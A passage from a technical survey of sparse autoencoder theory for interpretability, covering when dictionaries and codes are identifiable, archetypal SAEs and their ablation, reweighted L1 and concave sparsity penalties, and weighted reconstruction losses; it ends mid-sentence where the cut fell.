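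With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the coherence $\mu$ is at least 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents even for an ideal dictionary. Learned dictionaries have much higher coherence. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.56 to 0.84 for three standard types of SAE on the vision model DINOv2. At any coherence above one third, the guarantee covers only one active latent.

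The restricted isometry property is less pessimistic because it considers whole sets of directions instead of the worst pair. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. If this holds with $\delta < 1$ for all vectors with up to $2k$ active entries, two different codes with $k$ active entries cannot produce the same activation, because $D$ cannot map their difference to zero. The difficulty is checking it. An SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ has about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 latents.

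Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the property so that it applies only to sets that the data actually use, each set being the union of two observed codes. They estimated how nearly it holds on Pythia-160M. For each input they took the 80 latents with the largest values before TopK and computed

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} (\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

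where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those latents' directions. $R$ is zero if the directions are perpendicular. In general it equals the mean squared cosine between pairs, multiplied by $|S| - 1$, so 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about $79/768 \approx 0.10$. A TopK SAE scored 0.183, which means that latents likely to fire together overlap somewhat more than random directions would.

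That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the codes are unique. If one eigenvalue were zero, the 80 directions would be linearly dependent, but this would add only $1/80$ to the score.

### When the dictionary is unique

Identifying the dictionary requires samples with varied combinations of features, but no feature has to appear alone. Suppose there are three linearly independent features and exactly two are active in each sample. The activations containing $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie in one plane, and those containing $f_1$ and $f_3$ lie in another. The two planes intersect in a line, which gives the direction of $f_1$.

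The classical uniqueness theorem for dictionaries extends this to $k$ active features. It assumes that the spark exceeds $2k$ and that the data include at least $k + 1$ sufficiently varied activations for every possible set of $k$ features. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that can reproduce all the data with $k$-sparse codes is the true one, up to order and scale. With 4,096 features and $k = 40$, there are about $10^{96}$ such sets, so no dataset could meet this version of the condition. The argument with the planes requires far fewer sets, because two sets that share only one feature are enough to isolate that feature. Even that argument fails in the absorption example, because any two sets that contain "short" also share "starts with S".

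### Features that fire alone

These theorems concern the sparsest codes, whereas L1 training minimises the sum of latent values. Dorrell gives a condition for the L1 objective that uses separability, the counterpart of pure pixels. Every feature must fire alone in at least one activation, and in some activation no feature may fire. Let $s_j$ be the value of latent $j$ when its feature fires alone, and $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ its average over all the data. The condition is that for every feature $k$,

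$$\sum_{j \ne k} (1 - \cos\theta_{kj})\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}{s_j} \;\le\; 1.$$

If it holds, a code with one latent for each feature passes a test that every optimal code must pass. The test is the full version of the pairwise condition that rules out separate "dog" and "labrador" latents. It uses only activations where latent $k$ is off, with each latent divided by its average. Some weighted average of the resulting codes must equal $1 - \cos\theta_{kj}$ in every coordinate $j$ at once.

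An activation where only feature $j$ fires contributes $s_j/\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ to coordinate $j$ and nothing to the others, so it reaches the target there with a weight of $(1 - \cos\theta_{kj})\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]/s_j$. The weights in an average sum to one, so these solo activations are enough if their weights total at most one. Any remaining weight goes to the activation with no active features.

Now suppose the features are perpendicular and each always has the same value when it is on. The ratio $\mathbb{E}[z_j]/s_j$ is then the probability $p_j$ that feature $j$ is active, and the condition becomes

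$$\sum_{j \ne k} p_j \;\le\; 1.$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of other active features, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 exceeds the limit roughly fiftyfold. The condition could still hold if features were stronger when active alone, but they would have to be about 50 times as strong as usual. The condition therefore holds mostly for very sparse data, close to the regime in which Cui and colleagues prove that codes are correct.

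However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so missing it by a wide margin is only weak evidence that the true code fails the test. Activations with several active features only add codes to average over, which can make the test easier to pass but never harder. For example, suppose the features are perpendicular and fire independently. When feature $k$ is off, every other feature keeps its usual average, so the plain average of those codes is 1 in every coordinate, which is the target for perpendicular directions. The true code therefore passes at any L0, even if no feature ever fires alone.

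Dorrell also ran the test on groups of latents in the GPT-2 SAE whose pairs had all passed. He took the 25 latents that came closest to failing and tested each against up to 100 others. On four English datasets no group failed, and with 100 others the median total weight needed was 0.19–0.26, well below the limit of 1. On computer code, two of the 25 failed. These results describe the latents the SAE learned, which may not be the true features, and training may fail to find even true features that pass the test.

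### Recovery by controlling how often latents fire

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) model each activation as a sparse, non-negative combination of features, which may outnumber the dimensions. They prove that their training algorithm recovers all the features under certain conditions on this model.

The algorithm minimises reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty and controls sparsity separately, through each latent's encoder bias. It gives each latent a target firing frequency, then lowers the bias of any latent that fires too often and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. The optimiser updates the other weights as usual. TopK does not control how often each individual latent fires.

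The recovery proof covers a version of the method in which all latents share one target activation frequency. For language models, Chen and colleagues use ten groups of latents with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, because some features are much more common than others.

The definition of identifiability allows an alternative dictionary to split one true feature among several latents, provided that a non-negative combination of those latents has a cosine of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ with the feature. It allows less absorption. In the example with "short", the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction $c$, so the merged dictionary counts as a different solution for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.29. That dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, so a theorem with a smaller $\varepsilon$ needs an assumption that rules it out.

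On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 latents, the grouped method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and its results depended little on the choice of targets. It was also more consistent than TopK across three random seeds, though an L1 penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Those comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (roughly 200 or 33), ranked by how strongly or selectively they fire, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

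### Agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues set a more modest goal. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. Identifiability is necessary for reliable recovery, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because every run could learn the same merged latent for "short". Researchers can measure it on a real model without knowing the true features.

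Their theorem says that two SAEs will nearly agree if both meet these main assumptions:

- The directions in any two observed codes, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property.
- For every latent, some pair of observed codes shares that latent and no other.
- For any two latents, some pair of codes contains one each and has no latent in common.
- Latent values vary enough within each set of active latents.
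- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

The proof follows the argument with the planes. Each set of active latents in one SAE must span nearly the same subspace as some set in the other, and the intersection of two of these subspaces identifies the matching latent. Formalising the argument in the proof assistant Lean, with help from GPT 6 Astra, revealed that the assumption about varied latent values was too weak, so it was replaced.

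The theorem requires far smaller errors than current SAEs can achieve. For activations of length one and $k = 40$, every error must have a length below roughly 0.01, even with a perfectly conditioned dictionary. The lowest mean squared error the paper reports on Pythia-160M is 0.148, which corresponds to a length of about 0.38. The theorem therefore offers an explanation of what could make runs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for these SAEs.

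They made three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so the SAE no longer needs two latents for opposite directions. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on $R(S)$, which discourages overlap between latents likely to fire together. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoder pass with five steps:

$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0,$$

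where $S$ is a learned matrix that lets each step correct the previous code.

The table gives results for Pythia-160M and for synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either run. Dictionary cosine is the average absolute cosine between matched directions.

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Code overlap | Dictionary cosine | Pythia: error | Code overlap | Dictionary cosine |
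|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes worked almost perfectly. The comparison with TopK is unfair to TopK, though, because the true strengths could be negative, so a TopK SAE would have needed two latents for every feature and had only one. The comparison between iSAE and iSAE-ME is fairer, and it suggests that the encoder was the main remaining obstacle.

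On Pythia, the simplest change, AbsTopK alone, gave the most stable dictionary and codes. The overlap penalty reduced $R$ from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions, but made the SAE's own codes less stable. When Nelson and colleagues used a search to find codes for the same dictionaries, the penalty helped, raising overlap from 0.40 to 0.47. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least stable, slightly worse than plain TopK. They attribute this to optimisation. Their results also suggest that lower reconstruction error is not a reliable sign of progress towards a unique solution.

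Greater stability didn't make the latents more useful, either. Accuracy at predicting known concepts was 90.6% to 90.9% for all four SAEs. Plain TopK did best in a test of removing unwanted correlations by switching latents off.

### Dictionaries built from the data

Archetypal SAEs borrow more directly from unmixing. Fel and colleagues require every dictionary direction to lie in the convex hull of the activations. The dictionary is

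$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1,$$

where, in this formula only, each row of $D$ is one latent's direction. The rows of $C$ are fixed reference points, and training adjusts only the weights $W$. Using every activation as a reference point would be too expensive, so the authors group the activations with k-means clustering and use 32,000 cluster averages. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction so that it can leave the hull.

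Cluster averages are a poor substitute for pure samples. Suppose the image in the two-material example has pure pixels at 0 and 1, and one cluster contains the pixels from 0 to 0.2. Its average is about 0.1, so a dictionary built only from such averages would miss the true endmember at 0. The correction could close this gap, but then the convex hull would no longer determine the answer.

The relaxed archetypal dictionary was reportedly much more stable than TopK. On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.927 for the archetypal dictionary and 0.542 for TopK, and both explained about 89% of the variance. But the archetypal dictionary also had higher coherence (0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK), so it was further from meeting the classical condition for unique codes.

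Fel and colleagues also tested recovery of known objects. They made twelve sets of four-object collages and checked whether some latent could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs averaged 95–96% accuracy across four vision models, and TopK SAEs averaged 81–83%. The TopK result is weaker than it looks, because in a set of 20 equally common objects, a detector that always answered "absent" would be right 80% of the time. The archetypal result is stronger, but each dictionary had only 9 to 20 directions, far fewer than the activations had dimensions. The test therefore resembles hyperspectral unmixing more than recovery from superposition.

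### What the shared starting point contributes

In the published code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, and every run uses the same cluster averages. Archetypal SAEs therefore all start with the same dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs start with different random ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this difference explains the reported stability.

The main control was an ordinary TopK SAE with the same starting dictionary but no convex-hull constraint. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched directions from two runs (lower is more stable) and the fraction of variance explained.

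| SAE | DINOv2: distance | Explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary TopK SAE with a shared start was the most stable in both models. Adding the archetypal constraint made the runs agree less and worsened reconstruction. An archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off gave exactly the same numbers as the TopK SAE with a shared start. This checks the code but isn't independent evidence, because the two are the same model.

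In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs started from different random initializations. The average distance from each direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish "stability", where runs agree at the end, from "stabilization", where runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data constrain the solution.

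They also found that the measure can be inflated because activations often have a large average component, which all the cluster averages share. Directions that include this component have a high cosine with one another even if they differ in every other respect. Subtracting the average activation reduced the mean cosine between cluster averages from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia and from 0.298 to about zero in DINOv2. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, so it is unclear how much this inflated the published scores. The table above uses centred data, so it is unaffected.

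The ablation used only one class of images, one layer of Pythia and one set of hyperparameters. It also doesn't address the collage results, which a shared starting point doesn't obviously explain, since k-means alone scored only 76–77%. But the claim that convex hulls make SAE features reproducible now has little support.

### Looking for pure activations

Strictly pure activations are probably rare in language models. If an average of 50 features are active and they fire independently, the chance that no others fire when a given feature does is about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The true rate could be much higher, because real features aren't independent and some tokens may have far fewer active features than others. The closest known examples may be tokens with massive activations, whose vectors lie almost entirely along one direction.

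Pairs of activations that share just one feature should be much easier to find than pure samples, in which only one feature is active. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common features and 50 are active at a time. Two activations that both contain a given feature share, on average, $49^2/100{,}000 \approx 0.024$ others, so about 98% of such pairs would have nothing else in common. The data could therefore be varied enough to determine the directions of features that combine freely, even without pure samples. The exceptions are features that always occur with another feature.

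An SAE's codes are unreliable evidence that a token contains only one feature, because absorption and splitting can make a single latent fire alone on a token that contains several. It would be better to search for single-feature tokens in the activations directly. If a feature fires alone at different strengths, its activations lie along a single ray from the model's baseline activation. Researchers could therefore look for groups of tokens whose centred activations have nearly the same direction but different lengths. They would still need to rule out a fixed combination of features that grow and shrink together, which would produce the same pattern.

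Another approach is to construct purity by subtraction. If two texts differ in one concept only, the features they share cancel, and the difference between their activations should isolate that concept. This could work well for concepts that vary freely. It doesn't solve the problem of nested features. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the features for the words "short" and "stone", which both start with S. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

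$$(p + c) - (p + c') = c - c'.$$

If each word's true direction also contained some amount $t$ of the "starts with S" direction $p$, that amount would cancel too, so the contrast gives the same result for every $t$.

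## Reweighting the sparsity penalty

An L1 penalty depends on how large each latent's activation is, as well as on whether the latent is active. This causes shrinkage, and it can also give a code with several small activations a lower penalty than a code with one large activation. Reweighting gives each latent its own weight in the penalty, so that the total comes closer to a count of active latents.

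### Solve, set the weights, solve again

Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, start from a known dictionary $D$ and look for the code that solves

$$\min_z \sum_i w_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dz = x.$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is plain L1. The ideal weight for each latent would be one divided by its true value, and infinite if the latent is really off. The solution would then be the true code as long as the activation has at least as many dimensions as there are active latents and the dictionary has no unlucky linear dependencies. Nobody has those weights in advance, so the method estimates them:

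1. Solve with every weight equal to 1.
2. Set each weight to $w_i = 1/(|z_i| + \varepsilon)$, using the code just found.
3. Solve again with the new weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weights finite, so a latent that is zero in one round can return in the next. Candès and colleagues recommend setting it slightly below the expected size of the non-zero values.

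In one of their examples, the true code had 130 non-zero entries out of 512, and there were 256 equations for recovering it. Plain L1 missed 15 of the true entries and added 141 false ones. One reweighting reduced this to 6 missed and 132 false entries, and a second recovered the code exactly. In repeated trials with 100 equations and 256 unknowns, plain L1 reliably recovered codes with up to about 25 non-zero entries, and reweighting raised that limit to about 33.

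These gains depend on the non-zero entries having different sizes. They were drawn from a normal distribution, so some were large and easy to find, and lowering their weights made the smaller ones easier to find in the next round. When every non-zero entry was +1 or −1, reweighting helped very little.

### The log-sum penalty

The procedure looks like a rule of thumb, but it minimises a definite quantity, the log-sum penalty $\sum_i \log(|z_i| + \varepsilon)$. The logarithm is concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards and lies below each of its tangents. If $z^{\circ}$ is the current code, then

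$$\log(|z_i| + \varepsilon) \;\le\; \log(|z^{\circ}_i| + \varepsilon) + \frac{|z_i| - |z^{\circ}_i|}{|z^{\circ}_i| + \varepsilon}.$$

Only the weighted L1 term on the right-hand side, $|z_i|/(|z^{\circ}_i| + \varepsilon)$, depends on the new code. Each round therefore minimises an upper bound that equals the log-sum penalty at the current code, so the penalty cannot rise from one round to the next.

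The slope of a penalty is the rate at which it grows as a latent gets larger. L1 has a slope of 1 at every value. The log penalty with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, scaled to equal 1 for a latent of value 1, has a slope of 4.2 at zero, 0.38 at 1 and 0.04 at 10. It therefore pushes weak latents towards zero much harder than L1 does and barely shrinks strong ones.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the scaled penalty more like L0, but it also makes the procedure more likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum, because a concave penalty can have many local minima.

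### A wrong first answer that stays wrong

Candès and colleagues illustrate weighting with a code of three entries:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad z_{\text{true}} = (0, 1, 0).$$

Every exact solution has the form $(t,\; 1 - 3t,\; t)$. For $t$ between 0 and 1/3, its L1 norm is $1 - t$, so minimizing plain L1 gives $(1/3, 0, 1/3)$, which has a norm of 2/3, instead of the true code, which has a norm of 1.

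With weights, the cost becomes $w_2 + (w_1 + w_3 - 3w_2)\,t$, so the true code has the lowest cost if $w_2 < (w_1 + w_3)/3$. Weights of $(3, 1, 3)$ satisfy this, but Candès and colleagues chose them knowing the true code. The table compares them with the weights the procedure would compute at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Weights | Where they come from | Cost of (0, 1, 0) | Cost of (1/3, 0, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
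| (1, 1, 1) | Plain L1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (3, 1, 3) | Knowledge of the true code | 1 | 2 |
| (2.3, 10, 2.3) | Plain L1's answer | 10 | 1.5 |
| (3.3, 2, 3.3) | A rough guess, (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 2 | 2.2 |

Plain L1 sets the middle entry to zero, which gives that entry the highest weight, so the second round and every later one return the same wrong code. Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because reweighting would return the true code only if $1/\varepsilon < 2/(1 + 3\varepsilon)$, and no positive $\varepsilon$ satisfies that. The rough guess in the last row, whose middle entry is twice as large as the others, is enough to recover the true code in one step.

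In this example, the log-sum penalty $\sum_i \log(1 + |z_i|/\varepsilon)$ is 2.4 for the true code and 2.9 for the wrong one, and the true code has the lowest penalty of any exact solution for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/3. Reweighting therefore removes plain L1's objective mismatch but leaves an optimisation failure, because the procedure starts from the L1 solution and cannot move away from it.

If the current code has $k$ active entries, its reweighted penalty is a sum of $k$ terms $|z_i|/(|z_i| + \varepsilon)$, each less than 1. The next code's penalty can be no larger. Every entry that was off has weight $1/\varepsilon$, so the magnitudes of all such entries can total at most $k\varepsilon$ after one round. In the three-entry example this limit is 0.2, but the true code requires 1. In the example with 512 entries, plain L1's code had 256 active entries, so the limit was 25.6. The 15 missed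 entries were each below 0.49 and totaled at most 7.3, so there was plenty of room to restore them. Reweighting can therefore refine a first estimate that is roughly right, but it can also lock in one that is wrong.

The three-entry example also depends on the columns of $D$ having different lengths. Rescaling them to length one, as in an SAE, gives the true code an L1 norm of 1.41 and the other code 1.49, so plain L1 succeeds. But the limit of $k\varepsilon$ applies to any dictionary, and plain L1 can still fail with unit-length columns when several latents are active.

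### When the L1 norm is constant

Plain L1 has a more basic problem in hyperspectral unmixing. In sparse unmixing, researchers take a large library of known spectra and look for the few that explain each pixel. If the abundances are non-negative and sum to one, then

$$\lVert a \rVert_1 = \sum_j |a_j| = \sum_j a_j = 1$$

for every candidate. As Bioucas-Dias and colleagues point out, the penalty then drops out of the problem, leaving an ordinary least-squares fit with constraints.

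Suppose a library contains three spectra at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, and a pixel lies at 0.5. The pixel could be pure, with abundances $(0, 1, 0)$, or an equal mixture of the outer two, with abundances $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. Both solutions fit exactly, as does any weighted average of the two, and all have an L1 norm of 1.

A weighted sum can distinguish the pure explanation from the mixture. If the first estimate is $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are about $(2.9, 1.7, 2.9)$, so the pure explanation has a penalty of 1.7 and the mixture 2.9. But if the solver had returned $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, the weights would be $(2, 3.3, 2)$ and the mixture would have the lower penalty. Both estimates have the same L1 norm, so plain L1 doesn't determine which one the solver returns. The log-sum penalty is lower for the pure explanation because it has fewer active entries, but the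 pixel could still be a mixture.

The same effect explains the earlier tie between $d_1 + d_3$ and $d_2 + d_4$. All four directions had a third coordinate of 1, so the latent values had to sum to the activation's third coordinate, which was 2. The log-sum penalty can't break this tie either, because both codes have two active latents of value 1. Reweighting would return whichever pair the first estimate favoured, and the sparse result would not show that the other pair fit equally well.

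Unmixing researchers get around the constant L1 norm in several ways. The simplest is to drop the sum-to-one constraint, which Bioucas-Dias and colleagues say real images rarely satisfy. They report that L1 without the constraint often gives better results than least squares with it. Rasti and colleagues survey other methods that keep the constraint and replace L1 with $\sum_j a_j^q$ for some $q$ below 1, or a reweighted L1 penalty.

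### A reweighted unmixing method

Even without the constraint, plain L1 struggles when a library contains many similar spectra. *Double Reweighted Sparse Regression and Graph Regularization for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2018) describes a method that drops the constraint and gives the abundance of material $j$ in pixel $i$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{a_{ij} + \varepsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'j} + \varepsilon}.$$

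The first factor is the weight used by Candès and colleagues. The second depends on how much of the material the whole image seems to contain, so a library spectrum that contributes little to any pixel is heavily penalized in all of them. A separate graph term encourages pixels with similar spectra to have similar abundances.

One test used a simulated image of 100 × 100 pixels, made from nine materials in a library of 120. The method estimated the abundances more accurately than plain L1 at all three noise levels. It also beat a version with the same graph term but all weights equal to 1. This second comparison is better evidence for reweighting, because plain L1 also lacks the graph term. The two methods with double reweighting, this one and an earlier one, gave fewer false abundances than the others.

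The evidence from a real image is weaker. For the Cuprite mining district in Nevada, the researchers could only compare the abundance maps by eye with a 1995 mineral map, and all the methods gave broadly consistent maps. The simulated test was also easier than SAE training in that the library was fixed and contained the right spectra, so the weights only had to help find the code.

The second factor would be risky in an SAE because it would penalize rarely used latents heavily, and learning rare features already does little to reduce squared reconstruction error.

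### Concave penalties in sparse autoencoders

If an SAE's sparsity penalty is $\lambda \sum_i f(z_i)$ for some concave function $f$, the slope $f'(z_i)$ acts as the weight on latent $i$. Gradient descent recomputes this slope at every training step, so the SAE doesn't need separate rounds of reweighting.

To reduce shrinkage, in 2024 Jermyn and colleagues tried a tanh penalty, which levels off for large latents, and Riggs and Brinkmann tried a square root penalty. The table compares several penalties, each scaled so that it equals 1 for a latent of value 1. The last two columns give the penalties for "short" in the absorption example, where its code is (1, 1) under the true dictionary and (0, √2) under the merged one.

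| Penalty | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 10 | "Short", true dictionary | "Short", merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Square root | 0.32 | 3.16 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Tanh | 0.13 | 1.31 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Log, ε = 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 2 | 1.13 |
| Power 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.07 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i^p$. It keeps $p$ at 1 (ordinary L1) for the first 10,000 training steps, then lowers it steadily to 0.2. Training starts with L1 because a low $p$ seemed to trap it in local optima in early experiments. Candès and colleagues start from the plain L1 solution for the same reason.

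Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty. To compensate, Karvonen and colleagues multiply $\lambda$ by the ratio of the old penalty to the new one on recent batches. When they kept $\lambda$ fixed, the penalty was far too weak early on, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$.

They tested the method on two small transformers, one trained on chess and the other on Othello. The models' input is only lists of moves, but they represent the state of the board internally, so researchers can check an SAE against hundreds of known facts such as "there is a knight on f3". For each fact, they find the latent that detects it best and compute its F1 score. The coverage score is the average of these F1 scores over all the facts.

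SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs. They also matched Gated SAEs in reducing shrinkage. Gated SAEs sometimes did better at preserving the model's predictions, but they need 50% more computation per forward pass.

The coverage result suggests a benefit beyond correcting the size of the latents. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds some fraction of its own maximum, so scaling it up would not change the score. L1 also sets weak features to zero, and avoiding that could account for some of the gain.

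None of the SAEs came close to finding a latent for every fact. The best coverage of piece positions was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear readouts trained on the same activations. The SAEs may still have captured the models' features, because the researchers chose the facts and a model might represent a common arrangement of pieces as one feature.

### Separating selection from strength

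Gated SAEs address shrinkage by using an encoder that computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate values, which determine whether a latent fires, so it does not directly shrink the strengths. To keep the gate values informative, the loss also penalizes the error when they alone are used to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

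However, L1 still influences which latents are on, and better estimates of their strength cannot correct a bad selection. In the three-entry example, plain L1 selects the first and third entries, and refitting their values without a penalty gives 1/3 and 1/3 again.

Leaving latent values unpenalised can also make features harder to reproduce. In the GPT-2 experiment with Gated SAEs, the most important features became reproducible only after the loss also penalised these values. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, but it can also select among codes that reconstruct the input equally well.

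JumpReLU avoids shrinkage by passing any latent above its threshold through unchanged. Its usual penalty is L0, which is flat except for a jump at the threshold. Because the gradient of L0 is zero everywhere except at that jump, training uses an approximate gradient to adjust the thresholds.

In SAE research from 2025 and 2026, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK are more common than concave penalties on ReLU latents. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK and JumpReLU to study the choice of L0, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, and Nelson and colleagues modified them. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty still appear, often for comparison.

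### What a better count of latents leaves unsolved

All of these methods still assume that the sparsest code is the true one. In Cui and colleagues' example with two opposite features, the true code is $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ and the wrong one is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. No entry of the wrong code is larger than the corresponding true entry, so any penalty that rises with the size of the entries is lower for the wrong code.

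The more closely a penalty approximates L0, the more strongly it rewards absorption. Merging "starts with S" into the latent for "short" reduces the penalty on that word by 29% under L1, 41% under the square root, 46% under the power 0.2 and 50% under L0. Absorption also occurs in TopK SAEs, which don't have L1 shrinkage, so fixing shrinkage is not enough to prevent it.

Concave penalties do reduce the milder contamination that occurs when two features merely overlap. In the earlier example, L1 tilted the specific latent by about 5% towards the general feature. This tilt is proportional to the penalty's slope at the latent's value. The slope is 1 for L1 and 0.2 for the penalty with power 0.2, so switching to the power penalty reduces the tilt to about 1%.

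With strict nesting, the smaller slope only slows the start of the merge. As the specific latent encodes more of the general feature, the general latent's value on "short" falls. A concave penalty is steeper at lower values, so each further reduction lowers the penalty more than the last, until the general latent is off.

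## Reweighting the reconstruction error

A better sparsity penalty does not change the reconstruction term of the loss. Squared error penalizes an error of a given size equally in every coordinate of the activation, regardless of how the network uses that coordinate. To address this, researchers have tried weighting the coordinates, rescaling the activations before training, and adding a loss term for what linear predictors can recover from the reconstruction.

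### When the true dictionary minimises the loss

Cui and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proposed weighting the coordinates, based on a theory of what ordinary SAEs learn. They analyze a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that the true features fire independently and that each is off with probability $S$. The activation is $x = Da$, where the columns of $D$ are the true feature directions and $a$ holds the feature strengths.

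In their closed-form solution, the encoder $D^\top$, padded with unused latents if needed, minimises the squared error. The solution assumes that overlapping features form "digons" or "polygons". A digon is a pair of opposite directions. A polygon, in the proof, is a group of $p$ directions in which every pair has a cosine of $-1/(p-1)$, such as three directions 120 degrees apart or four pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron. A group of $p$ features therefore takes up $p - 1$ dimensions, and the densest arrangement is opposite pairs, with two features per dimension. That is very little superposition compared with the 32 latents per dimension in the SAEs that Cui and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M.

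The closed form also fails in a simple case that meets its assumptions. Three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the SAE has four latents that point up, down, left and right. With ReLU, each opposite pair passes one coordinate through unchanged, so this SAE reconstructs every activation in the plane exactly. The true dictionary left a squared error of 0.03 in the earlier example with the same three directions. The proof wrongly assumes that a zero average residual implies a zero gradient, and even a zero gradient would not establish a global minimum.

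The result for extremely sparse features is sounder, since it requires only that no two true directions have a positive cosine. If feature $j$ is active alone, the encoder's dot product with $f_j$ equals the feature's strength and its other dot products are zero or negative, so ReLU leaves exactly the true code. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every input with any active features has just one. But the features have to be very sparse. With an average of 0.1 active features per input, about 5% of the inputs with any active features have more than one, and with an average of 1, about 42% do. SAEs for language models typically activate dozens of latents per token.

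Cui and colleagues also state that in this regime the solution is unique, up to order, when there are as many latents as features. Four features in a plane, forming two opposite pairs at right angles, are a counterexample. Rotating all four together by any angle gives a dictionary that still reconstructs every activation exactly. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later paper that shares two authors with the first. In their experiment with four true directions, the error was close to zero but the learned directions matched none of them.

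A sparsity penalty would help here. A cross rotated by 45 degrees needs two latents of value 0.71 to represent one feature of strength 1, which raises L0 from 1 to 2 and L1 from 1 to 1.41. Tang and colleagues instead add a loss term that ties some latents to directions already known to be meaningful. On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, this raised the share of the remaining features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%.

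### The gap between two losses

The case for weights starts from a comparison of two losses. Let $z$ be the SAE's code and $r = a - z$ its error. The loss one would like to minimise is the true-feature loss, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r \rVert^2$. With the true dictionary, the reconstruction error is $\mathbb{E}\lVert Dr \rVert^2$, so the gap between the two is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r^\top (D^\top D - I)\, r \,\big].$$

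The gap is zero if the code is correct, or if the directions are all perpendicular. Cui and colleagues try to narrow it with a weighted SAE, whose loss multiplies the error in each coordinate $k$ by a positive weight $\gamma_k$:

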